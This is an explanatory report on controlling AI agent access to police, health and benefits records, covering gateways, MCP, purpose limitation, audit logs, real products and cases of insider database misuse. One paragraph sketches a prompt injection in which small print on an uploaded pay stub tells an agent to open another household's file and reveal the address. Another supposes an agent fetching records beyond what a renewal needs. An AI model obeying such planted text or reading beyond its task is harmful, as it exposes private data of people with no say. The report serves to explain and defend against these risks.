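# Controlling AI agent access to sensitive government and health databases

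## AI agents, sensitive records and the path of a query

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as database queries, to finish a task a person has set. Police forces, hospitals and benefits offices hold large databases about individuals, and an agent connected to one can search it much faster than a clerk. Access control for agents means the rules and software that determine which records an agent may open, on whose behalf and for what purpose, and how each search is logged. Most of the tools come from older work in computer security and privacy law, much of which assumes that a person, or a program with fixed instructions, decides what to look up.

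An agent uses other software through tool calls, each of which is a single request, such as to open a record or search for a name. Software called a gateway usually sits between the agent and the database, where it checks each tool call and either passes it on or refuses it. The person a record is about, called the data subject, takes no part in the exchange and usually does not know it is happening.

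### From chatbot to agent

A plain chatbot works with the text that someone gives it. A caseworker who pastes in a pay stub and asks for the monthly total has decided what the model will see. If the answer depends on a second document, the model can only suggest fetching it, and the caseworker has to fetch it. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes the user's role this way: "you become its hands".

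An agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks the next action, until the task is done. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision.

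That loop changes where privacy can fail. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that with a chatbot, an organisation could protect privacy in one place, by filtering the final answer. With an agent, sensitive data also passes through the queries, the rows they return, the details the agent sends to other tools and the notes it saves, before anyone reads an answer. A simple question-answering interface issues one query, which the user could read, but a more autonomous agent writes its own queries, decides which sources to combine and retrieves more than it reports. The person who reads the answer may never learn what the agent opened.

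The distinction between the two is somewhat unclear for systems that fetch passages from a document collection and then answer from them. Booth and colleagues exclude these systems from their project, while Lahjouji and Colaco include them because they can also leak private documents.

### What the records hold

A criminal-history file typically identifies someone by name, date of birth and fingerprints, and lists arrests, charges, court outcomes and sentences. An arrest can stay on file even if prosecutors dropped the case.

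Patient records are broader. They are usually exchanged in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that Health Level Seven International (HL7) maintains. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, which software can request individually or together. The overview in HL7's *FHIR CI-Build* lists information such as health problems, allergies, care plans, referrals, medications, immunizations, diagnostic reports, bills and insurance claims. This division helps with access control because a rule can let an agent read a patient's allergies but not the rest of the record.

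Benefits files also hold a lot of personal information. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs it with the states. In 2025, USDA announced a national database of everyone who has received SNAP or applied for it. According to USDA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025), the database holds names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, home addresses, benefit card numbers and transaction records. In a privacy assessment of the same system, USDA (2025) also ticked the boxes for immigration status, marital status, employment and education, but left those for medical information and police records empty.

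The case file in a state office contains more information. Under the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *Verification* (2026), a chapter of the state's SNAP manual, caseworkers verify an applicant's disability, medical expenses, rent and child support payments. The evidence can include a doctor's statement and, if a computer match suggests that a household member is in prison, a Department of Corrections printout or a parole officer's statement. An agent with access only to benefits data can therefore reach parts of people's medical and criminal histories.

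Nobody can reverse the disclosure of a date of birth, a diagnosis or an arrest by changing it, as they could a leaked password. An agency can ask a recipient to delete a copy but has little means of knowing whether other copies exist. Even if every copy is deleted, a landlord who has learned that a tenant was in prison will still know it. Agents add a technical problem because many of them save notes in a memory that lasts from one session to the next. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that yet meets the obligation to delete or revoke data already written there. An operator can avoid this problem by running the agent without lasting memory.

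### How the agent connects

Agents and databases need a shared format for tool calls. A common one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP's maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, since one kind of connector serves many kinds of device. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

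MCP and FHIR do different jobs and can work together. In *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, the US government's health IT office describes MCP as a layer on top of FHIR. A tool call then becomes a request to read a FHIR resource, search for one or propose a change.

### One request, from the question to the log

Suppose a SNAP renewal is due for a household of four in Georgia. The household has two working parents, who together earn $3,400 a month, and two young children. Nobody in it is disabled or aged 60 or older. The caseworker asks an agent whether the household still qualifies.

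USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memorandum to state agencies, gives the income limits for October 2026 to September 2027. A household of four in the 48 contiguous states may have a gross income of up to $3,575 a month and a net income of up to $2,750. The family's $3,400 is under the gross limit. For the net test, the caseworker subtracts a fifth of the earnings ($680) and a standard deduction of $229, which leaves $2,491, also under the limit. Rent could not make the family fail the net test, but it could lower the net figure further and so raise the benefit, up to a maximum of $1,023 a month for four people.

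Beyond the arithmetic, Georgia's rules require a caseworker at renewal to verify gross income and the immigration status of any household member who is not a citizen, follow up on prison matches, and check anything that looks incomplete or questionable. These checks still involve only a small part of the information the state holds on the family.

The system first has to authenticate the person asking, which means confirming who they are. For the national SNAP database, USDA's revised notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires users to sign in either with a government identity card and a PIN or through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. The system also has to check the person's authorization, meaning what they may do once signed in, because a caseworker can prove her identity and still have no official reason to open a particular file. The same notice restricts access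 to people who need the information for their official duties and have the right clearances or permissions.

The agent turns the question into tool calls. It might request the case file, then recent wages, then a check against SAVE, the federal system for verifying immigration status. It might also fetch the child support history and several years of card transactions, because nothing in the question ruled them out. The caseworker typed one sentence and did not specifically approve any of these searches. Computer security commonly relies on least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply that rule to an agent whose necessary actions may be hard to predict at deployment, but they do not answer the question.

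The agent may pass along the caseworker's own permissions, or it may sign in with a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. With a service account, the database may be unable to identify which of two hundred caseworkers typed the question.

**The gateway.** This step determines what the agent may read. Under the version of the protocol that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on July 28, a tool call sent over the web names the tool in a header, so a gateway can authorize or refuse the call without opening the body of the message. In the project's sample request, the header names a tool called "search", and the search term is in the body. In the SNAP case, the header might name a tool for opening case files, while the family's case number would be in the body. A gateway that checks only headers can block an agent from using the prison-match tool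 altogether, but it cannot tell whether the agent is requesting the file of the family whose renewal is due or the files of the caseworker's neighbors. To tell them apart, the gateway has to inspect the body as well, or the database has to make the check itself.

The health IT office advises organisations to set finer limits by defining which kinds of resource an AI system can reach, how far back it can look, and whether it can only read records or can also propose changes that a human must approve. A similar rule for benefits might let the agent read two months of wages for one case and draft the renewal, while the caseworker makes the decision.

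The database runs the query and returns what matches. How much it returns depends on the tool's design. One version returns the whole case file, while another returns a single line stating that income is below the limit. The returned data is added to the text the model is working from. From there it can end up in the answer, the agent's memory or another tool call, so the next step is to decide where it may go.

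The last of these is easy to overlook. Georgia's manual has a rule for human caseworkers who contact a landlord or an employer to confirm a fact. They must disclose only what is absolutely necessary and should avoid revealing that the household has applied for benefits. An agent that emails the landlord to confirm the rent "for a SNAP renewal" breaks that rule by sending the message, even if it exports no records in bulk and its final answer to the caseworker contains nothing improper.

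Under the principle that privacy lawyers call purpose limitation, an organisation may not freely use data for one purpose when it collected them for another. The State of Oklahoma's *Disclosure of household and public information* (2021) restates the federal rule for SNAP, which lets people directly connected with administering or enforcing the program, or certain other assistance programs, use SNAP household information. Renewing the family's benefits plainly fits that rule, but helping a friend screen a prospective tenant does not, even though the tool call and the rows it returns could be identical. Software can enforce purpose limitation only if something besides the query, such as a case number with a renewal date, ties the search to a reason.

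The audit log records who opened which data, when, and for what stated reason. For the SNAP request, a useful entry would name the caseworker as well as the agent. The health IT office recommends logs that tie each AI request to specific users, agents and organisations. An entry that gives only the agent's service account would show that software opened the family's file at 10:42, but not which caseworker it was acting for. Logs also need protection, because a log that stores full queries and results is another copy of the sensitive data. Lahjouji and Colaco list the logging system among the places where an attacker could read information that never appears in an answer.

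Official guidance on much of this is unfinished. In November 2026 NIST's cybersecurity center was still collecting comments on its agent identity project, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* records. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the center now writes where it used to write "AI".)

### Misuse and break-in

Now suppose the caseworker types the same question about a former partner's household. The sign-in is genuine, and the software may well authorize the search, since opening case files is part of the job. But using valid access for an improper purpose is insider misuse. If a stranger steals the caseworker's credentials and runs the query, that is entry without permission, even though the database receives the same request. USDA's privacy assessment roughly separates the two, though insiders appear in both entries. One entry covers misuse by employees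 or third parties, deliberate or not, and another covers breaches through hacking, accidental disclosure or insider threats.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A stronger sign-in can keep the stranger out but won't stop the caseworker. A supervisor who compares searches with assigned cases might catch the caseworker. The same review might also flag the stranger's search, but under the caseworker's name.

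Agents also make prompt injection possible, which fits neither description well. In a prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in the data it reads for an instruction. For example, an applicant could upload a pay stub with small print telling the agent to open another household's file and include the address in its reply. If the agent complies, it is using a valid login and acting on an honest caseworker's request, but the person who wrote the small print never had permission to open any file.

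## Where agents are connected to police, health and benefits records

The Georgia renewal was a hypothetical case. Real products that connect AI to personal records differ mainly in how much autonomy they have. The simplest ones summarize a file that someone has already opened. Search tools look for records when a person asks, and planning agents run a series of queries, using each result to choose the next. Many products combine these functions, so the categories are rough.

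It helps to distinguish between types of AI product because they fail in different ways. A summarizer can misstate the file it is given, but it can't open another person's file. A planning agent might, and whoever gave it the task may not notice. Whether software can add to records is a separate question from whether it can search them. A tool that drafts police reports may look nothing up and still add a sentence that stays on someone's record for years.

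### Police

Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes two AI features from Mark43, a software company that serves more than 300 public safety agencies. BriefAI summarizes case information for investigators and supervisors, and ReportAI drafts reports from dispatch records and body camera footage. The article does not describe BriefAI searching files outside the case. ReportAI comes closer to writing records, since its draft can become the official report once an officer approves it. Each police agency chooses which features to turn on and who can use them, and the system keeps audit logs of AI-assisted activity.

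Mark43 told Stateline that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating the features. That count could include departments that rely on them every day and others that have only seen a demonstration. The company says it aims to reduce paperwork, but the article gives no figure for time saved.

The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services division runs the national systems for fingerprints and criminal histories. According to AFCEA's *AI Brings Speed to Law Enforcement*, its assistant director, Timothy Ferguson, told a conference in Washington that the division had 28 uses of AI, including summarizing data, research assistance, coding and writing. He also described its use at the National Threat Operations Center, where staff assess calls about possible threats. After software transcribes a call, AI summarizes the examiner's notes and sends an alert if something in the form may match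 a specific threat. None of these examples has AI searching criminal histories on its own, so the 28 uses are not a count of agents.

The FBI is wary of commercial products because they may connect to the internet without leaving that choice to the user, according to Katie Noyes, its chief AI officer. She said that sensitive data has to stay inside the bureau's own environment, so its AI tools are usually made for specific FBI purposes. The concern applies particularly to agents, because even one that only reads FBI files could disclose information by putting a name from a file into a web search.

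Speakers at the conference reported few measured benefits from searching records. The most exact figure in AFCEA's account, 11,000 hours saved in 30 days at Customs and Border Protection, came from helping programmers write code. Kevin Davis, the police chief of Fairfax County, Virginia, said that AI-drafted reports would be more complete and accurate because officers now ask more detailed questions on the scene. He may be right, but he was giving his impression of his own department.

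Arkansas is developing a shared cloud platform, the Arkansas Criminal Intelligence Network, to connect data from police agencies across the state and support AI analysis. Stateline does not say what an AI tool could read there or who would approve a search. Those details will matter more on a shared platform than in a single department's system, because one login could give access to many departments' files.

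#### Flock's OS Investigate

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and store their license plate numbers in databases that police can search. Some officers have used these searches to follow partners and rivals. In August 2025 the company announced a tool that lets users search in ordinary language and shows a few dozen relevant images in seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). An officer using such a tool still decides what to look for.

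A newer Flock product, OS Investigate (first called Nightshift), leaves more to the software. It can connect vehicle scans with police case files, arrest records, 911 dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases, according to *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026). The article summarizes the findings of WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron, who reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's own login pages.

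Officers can start a search with a license plate, as usual, or they can supply a place, a period and a kind of behavior, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. Of the prompts that WIRED examined, 19 search for patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. One prompt lists the vehicles that a neighborhood's cameras recorded most often during the previous two weeks, in order to find likely witnesses. Another finds any vehicle that stopped at three or more shops within three days.

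Critics understandably call this fishing for suspects. If 40,000 vehicles pass a town's cameras in three days and 2 percent of them stop at three or more shops, the search returns 800 vehicles. If a gang of shoplifters drives one of them, the other 799 belong to people running errands. The tool can then link a plate to names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts, so an officer could learn a lot about people nobody suspected of anything before the search.

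One prompt in the files looks a lot like the work of a planning agent. It calls for finding people arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and preparing a detailed "workup" on three of them. An officer can run it without naming any of the three. Since arrests from dropped cases can stay on file, the list could include people who have never been convicted.

WIRED could see the prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. For example, the servers might refuse any search that lacks a case number, and the exposed files would not show this. The files also don't make clear whether the model chooses its own steps or follows a fixed script. Constantin's summary describes the tool compiling leads and does not mention it changing police records.

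Flock says that OS Investigate is still in testing, and Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that a small group of law enforcement agencies is trying it. The main claim about its benefits comes from Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, who said in Police1's *Up close Flock Safety’s amplified intelligence reshapes modern policing* that Nightshift does in a minute what takes crime analysts days. His claim is about speed, but a fast list of leads helps only if enough of them are good, and a bad lead harms both the police and the person on the list.

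#### The warning about "agentic policing"

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University (not the FBI official mentioned above), expects tools like these to reverse the order of an investigation. "We’ve never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he told Stateline. Police would put their data into an AI model and ask it for the most likely suspect, and then they and prosecutors would check whether the answer was accurate.

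Companies reply that officers review and approve whatever the AI produces. This only partly answers Ferguson's objection, since he already assumes that someone will check the answer. He questions how reliable that check is once the software has supplied a name. Ordinary facts, such as a car parked near the scene, can then start to look like confirmation, and the officer may not know which other people the software evaluated but did not name. Jason Richards, a former FBI assistant director, told AFCEA's audience about a safer approach, in which AI helps to corroborate and other evidence confirms or contradicts what it finds.

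Ferguson's argument is best read as a forecast, but OS Investigate is a reason to take it seriously. When he discussed agentic AI on a podcast in September 2026, Center for Humane Technology's *Flock is Just the Beginning*, the producers added a clarification that his account was theoretical and concerned a tool that police may use one day, "not something actively used on the ground today." WIRED had published its findings on OS Investigate about three weeks earlier. The tool has some of the features that worry Ferguson, including joined databases and searches that start without a suspect. But a test with a few agencies is far from routine use, and WIRED's findings don't show police asking the tool who committed a particular crime and building a case on the answer.

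### Health

OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to medical records in two products, one for hospitals and one for patients. The hospital version works with Epic, a widely used electronic records system. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), clinicians can ask, for example, what has changed since a patient's last visit or which recent lab results to review. ChatGPT draws on appointment notes, test results, medications and specialists' documents, and it points back to the chart so clinicians can check its answers. Clinicians can use it in ChatGPT or, in supported setups, inside Epic, as Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* also reports.

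This is a search tool that also does some planning. When a clinician asks a question about one patient, such as "what has changed?", the software has to work out which parts of the chart matter. The announcement describes reading, summarizing and preparing work for staff to review, but doesn't mention writing to the chart. A hospital's workspace administrator has to enable the connection, and individual accounts cannot use it. The announcement doesn't mention a step for patient approval.

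OpenAI asked physicians to rate ChatGPT's responses across 27 clinical uses, including medication reviews and handoff summaries. They rated the responses safe in 99.1 percent of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39. In a separate evaluation, they rated the accuracy of more than 93 percent of responses as good or better for each of five data sources. These results are useful evidence of answer quality, although they come from the company that sells the product. They don't measure whether clinicians save time or patients do better, and OpenAI doesn't report whether ChatGPT opened more of a chart than a question required. The head of UCSF Health, a pilot partner, said only that the technology "has the potential to reduce time spent synthesizing data."

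#### Records that patients connect themselves

In the patient version, the user is normally also the person the records describe. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this version for adults in the United States on July 23, 2026. People can connect Apple Health, One Medical, Function Health and records from supported hospital systems. The hospital records include those held in Epic and Oracle Health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

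An earlier version of ChatGPT Health kept health questions in a separate part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* explains that it fetched medical records through b.well, a health data network, and that each app needed the user's explicit permission to connect to health data. OpenAI then found that more than 70 percent of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside that area. It now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation if the user agrees. For example, a person who asks for a restaurant may get a suggestion that takes a dietary restriction into account. This is convenient, but the software now has to determine when a request about dinner warrants consulting medical information.

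By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses the records. The user can approve each request or choose "always allow," which turns the prompts off and leaves ChatGPT to decide when a record is relevant. ChatGPT can also act through other connected services, for instance by sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data. OpenAI says that extra safeguards check whether such sharing matches what the user asked for, and that ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions.

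When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details that ChatGPT has already used in a conversation remain there until the user deletes the conversation. The evidence of benefit consists mostly of test scores and comments from early users, neither of which measures anyone's health. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks, and one early user said that the tool had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline.

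#### Tools for building other agents

Google offers components that developers can use to build their own agents. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Healthcare API with MCP and other agents* explains how to connect AI programs, including Claude Desktop and several coding assistants, to clinical data through MCP, the protocol for tool calls described earlier. The guide lists 16 tools, some of which describe the databases, while others read FHIR records or medical images in DICOM, the usual format for scans.

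All 16 tools are read-only. The guide calls for two roles, a FHIR resource reader and a DICOM viewer, so an agent with just those permissions could not change a diagnosis. It could still search for patients who match given criteria, get a single FHIR resource, or retrieve a patient's record together with related resources. It could also retrieve past versions of a resource, which might let it read a diagnosis that a doctor has since corrected.

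The model can combine these tools in any order, so this setup can support an agent that plans its own steps. If asked to find patients who missed a follow-up scan, it could search for patients, open their records one by one and then look for images. The guide is documentation and does not report that any hospital uses the tools this way. It also describes no approval step for individual patients. A developer who wants one has to rely on the AI program's permission prompts or build it.

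Epic is also adding AI to its own software. At its user conference in August 2025, it announced three assistants: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. Epic planned for Art to summarize charts before visits, draft notes and prepare orders for clinicians to approve. Preparing orders is riskier than answering questions, because a tired clinician may approve a plausible draft without reading it closely. The announced products were at different stages, and the presentation did not show how well they would work in hospitals.

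### Does a hospital have to let an agent in?

US information-blocking rules generally prohibit health care providers, companies that make certified records software and health information exchanges from interfering with access to electronic health information, unless a law requires it or an exception applies. The rules date from before AI agents were common, so it is not entirely clear whether a hospital breaks them if it gives a doctor access but denies it to the doctor's AI agent.

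The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) tried to settle this in a proposed rule, HTI-5. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the definitions of "access" and "use" would include automated means. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* quotes the proposed text as covering these means "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems."

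ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, without that change. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), amends Parts 170 and 172 of the federal health regulations, whereas the information-blocking rules are in Part 171. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC has postponed its decision. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for makers of records software, had raised concerns about the proposed changes and welcomed the delay.

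Agents may have some protection anyway. In an FAQ, ONC says that interfering with access by automation technologies, including agentic AI, "could implicate" the existing information blocking rules, because the definition of information blocking does not depend on how someone seeks the data. ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2026) dates that answer to December 2025, so it does not rely on the change that ONC later deferred.

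The word "could" matters because a hospital can still refuse if an exception applies, such as those for privacy and security. The answer also does not make the agent itself a person with a right to records. A blanket ban on AI agents looks riskier for a hospital than a refusal it can tie to a specific security problem. Without the new definition, though, a hospital's lawyers have to argue from general wording and an official's reading of it.

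The delay also affects whether agents can modify health records. One existing exception includes a condition that can cover a refusal when a third party wants to modify health information. ONC had proposed removing this condition, partly because it thought software companies could use it to hold back competitors, but the final rule leaves Part 171 unchanged, so the condition remains. However, in the final rule ONC mentions MCP by name and says it wants future data connections to "move beyond read-only interactions."

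ONC did adopt one change that reduces what hospitals learn about some AI tools. From January 2025, certified records software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, covering who built it, what data it learned from, how well it performed and its known risks. The final rule drops that requirement, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. The requirement applied to predictive tools and was never a general safety check on agents, but a hospital that wants the same information will now have to ask for it in its contract. Most of the final rule is due to take effect on December 27, 2026.

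### Benefits

Benefits offices have automated parts of their work for decades, mostly with programs that follow fixed rules. For example, federal rules for Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, require states renewing someone's coverage to try to confirm eligibility from data they already have or can get electronically before asking for documents. A program can look up the person's wages, compare them with the income limit and renew the coverage if the person still qualifies.

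Such a program already writes to the record, which the police and hospital search tools above mostly do not. But a programmer decided in advance which records it reads. A planning agent would be most useful when the records disagree. If a wage database still lists a job that the person left in March, someone has to decide whether to check a newer source, call the employer or write to the person. An agent that can make that choice could also open records that the renewal doesn't require.

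The pressure to automate these checks is growing. A 2025 federal law requires states to begin checking many adults on Medicaid, by January 2027, to see whether they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. People who are medically frail are exempt, so a check on someone's working hours can lead to a search of their medical history. A state that uses an agent for these checks would need to decide how much of that history the agent may search. An answer of only "exempt" or "not exempt" from a doctor or a claims database would reveal much less than the diagnosis.

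#### Claims for disability and medical treatment

The US Social Security Administration has used a tool called IMAGEN to help its staff find relevant evidence in disability applicants' medical files, which can run to hundreds of pages. In this report's rough classification, IMAGEN is a search tool that stays within one applicant's file. A human examiner decides the claim. Faster reading would help applicants, who often wait months for a decision, but only if the tool doesn't miss the evidence that proves their case.

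In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a six-year test called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review whether certain procedures meet Medicare's rules, based on the medical documents that a doctor's office submits. Software may help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may turn one down.

The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. This makes savings a poor measure of success, since a wrongful refusal saves money too. A better test would count how many refusals a second reviewer overturns and track what happened to the patients in the meantime. WISeR is a limited trial, and it is closer to document review than to an agent that searches freely through Medicare's databases.

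#### Fraud and debt

Fraud software often searches for a suspicious pattern and then identifies the people who fit it, much as OS Investigate does. USDA has long used a system called ALERT to scan SNAP card transactions for signs that a store is trading benefits for cash, and investigators follow up on what it finds. An agent with access to the national SNAP database described earlier could in principle apply the same method to households, for example by looking for cards used in two distant towns on the same day. Some of the people it found would be committing fraud, but others would have lent their card to a daughter who was buying their groceries.

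Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a benefits system can do with little data and no AI agent. From 2015, the government compared people's yearly income from tax records with the income they reported every two weeks while on benefits. When the two seemed to conflict, the software often spread the yearly figure evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The student had truthfully reported no income from January on, but the calculation made it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 every fortnight. The government then demanded money back and made people prove the figure wrong. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

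The harm came from letting the software create a debt without a person first checking whether the debt was real. Tighter limits on what the software could read would not have prevented this, because it needed only two sets of income figures. An agent might have noticed that the student's job ended in December, but it might also have produced a more convincing explanation for the same wrong debt. A person would therefore still need to check the pay records before the letter went out.

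#### The GOV.UK pilot

The UK government has planned an agent for members of the public. In January 2026 Anthropic said the government had chosen the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's services website. The first version was to help people look for work, find training and understand what support they could get. Unlike a plain chatbot, it was meant to guide people through a process and remember the context between visits.

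Anthropic said that users would control what the assistant remembered and could opt out. This gives them a role in approval that applicants don't have when an office runs an agent on their files. The assistant's memory could also become a new sensitive record, since someone looking for work may mention an illness, a criminal conviction or a debt. The announcement described a pilot and contained no results. Anthropic did not say that the assistant would decide claims or open other people's benefits files, which would require far more access than helping someone find a training course.

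## Misuse by people who have permission

Insider misuse, such as the caseworker's search for a former partner's household, is hard to block because a permission check has no information about motive. If a police officer is allowed to search license plates, the check approves a search for an ex-wife's car just as it would for a stolen one.

People can know exactly what someone searched for and still disagree about why. DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), an article on a site that campaigns against Flock's cameras, reports that a detective in Milton lost his job after running his wife's plate seven times. His lawyer says he ran the searches because of a medical emergency. The log entries could look the same whether he was trying to help his wife or to keep watch on her.

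### The Costa Mesa case and others like it

In April 2026, Robert Josett, a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to three misdemeanors after prosecutors accused him of tracking his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals. MyNewsLA lists the offenses as unauthorized computer access and fraud, annoying or repeated phone calls, and contempt of court for violating a restraining order. He received probation.

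Prosecutors said that between June and December 2023 he made 13 queries unrelated to his job in the California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System (CLETS), the state's police database. New Santa Ana (2026) reports that he looked up his mistress, someone she had dated and his wife. He also searched the department's Flock license plate reader system for the cars of his mistress and her romantic interests so he could follow them. His job gave him access to both systems.

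The department put Josett on leave in December 2023. According to Police1, prosecutors said he used the plate reader system again in June 2024 to track the mistress's new boyfriend in Torrance. Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026) says he had lost his job by then, while other accounts say he was still on leave. Either way, the department could have prevented that search by closing his account, without judging his motive. The 2023 searches were harder to prevent because he was still a working officer with proper reasons to use the same databases.

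Stateline lists similar allegations in Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Illinois, Kansas, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Wisconsin. Another, among the most extreme, comes from Shively, Kentucky. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that investigators found 2,048 searches by one patrol officer between January and May 2026, all for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. He made 241 of them during 20 days when she had a protection order against him. He cited a narcotics investigation as the reason, but officials say she was never the subject of one. Police arrested him in August on charges of official misconduct and unlawful computer access.

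People with access to a database sometimes misuse it on behalf of others. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) collects reported incidents involving automated license plate readers (ALPRs). In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running 10 searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access to the system. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer for looking up an undercover investigator's vehicle at the request of a drug suspect.

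### Van Buren and the federal hacking law

The Charlotte allegation closely resembles the facts of *Van Buren v. United States*, the leading US case on insider misuse, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo recorded the request and took the recording to the local sheriff's office, and the FBI then set up a test. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to run the license plate of a woman he had supposedly met at a strip club, saying he wanted to make sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the plate from his patrol car with his own valid login and found a record the FBI had created.

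Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act covers people who enter a computer without authorization and people who "exceed authorized access." It defines the second group as those who use permitted access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain." He had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

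The case depended largely on the word "so." The government argued that "so" referred to the circumstances of a search, including its purpose. On that reading, an employee could lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it again to help with a job application to a competitor. Van Buren argued that "so" meant only "by using a computer that one may use." On his reading, if he could open the record on that computer, he was entitled to obtain it for any reason.

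The Court agreed with Van Buren and overturned his conviction 6–3, SCOTUSblog reports. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion described the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system. The majority worried that the government's reading would make it a crime to send personal email from a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that whether someone is "entitled" to information naturally depends on whether they have proper grounds for getting it.

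After the ruling, an officer's bad motive alone does not make a permitted search a crime under this act. The act therefore fails to cover much the same misuse that a permission check fails to stop. It also gives police departments a legal reason to keep permissions narrow, because an officer who gets into a part of the database that is closed to them may still be violating the act. The Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a database off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

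*Van Buren* did not settle what other laws prohibit. When the Orange County District Attorney's Office (2026) announced charges against another officer in April 2026, it said that using CLETS for anything other than law enforcement is a crime. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged a Bell police officer accused of misusing driver records and putting a GPS tracker on an ex-girlfriend's car, and he faces up to three and a half years in jail (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2026). In Idaho, however, the attorney general concluded that a sheriff had committed no crime by searching for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times.

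Penalties can be light even after a conviction. NBC 26 reports that a Milwaukee officer who made more than 170 searches for personal reasons received a year of probation and a $500 fine. His plea deal also required him to resign, and losing a career may deter many officers more than the sentence does.

### Snooping in health records

Hospital staff misuse records too, sometimes out of curiosity. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed to pay $240,000 to settle a case with the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights. The office had investigated reports that 23 security guards in the emergency department used their logins to read the records of 419 people without a job-related reason.

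Tighter permissions might have prevented much of this, since a guard rarely needs to read treatment notes. They would do less to stop a nurse in the same department, who may have to open the chart of any patient who arrives. If the nurse looks up a neighbor, the hospital has to find out whether the neighbor was a patient that night and whether the nurse was involved in their care. An agent that summarizes charts could make the nurse's search quicker and more revealing, because it could pick out an embarrassing diagnosis from years of routine notes.

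### What the counts measure

In 2016 the Associated Press published a national investigation of police database misuse. Its reporters requested records from state agencies in all 50 states and police departments in about three dozen of the largest cities, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which an officer or employee was fired, was suspended or resigned. The Daily Herald, which carried the story, also gives more than 250 cases that ended in reprimands, counseling or other lesser discipline, for a total of at least 575 in three years.

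The true number was probably higher, because a search was counted only if someone suspected it, the department investigated and disciplined the person, and the record reached the reporters. A department that never looked for misuse could report none. The CBS News version of the story notes that no single agency tracked such abuse nationwide and that departments kept inconsistent records.

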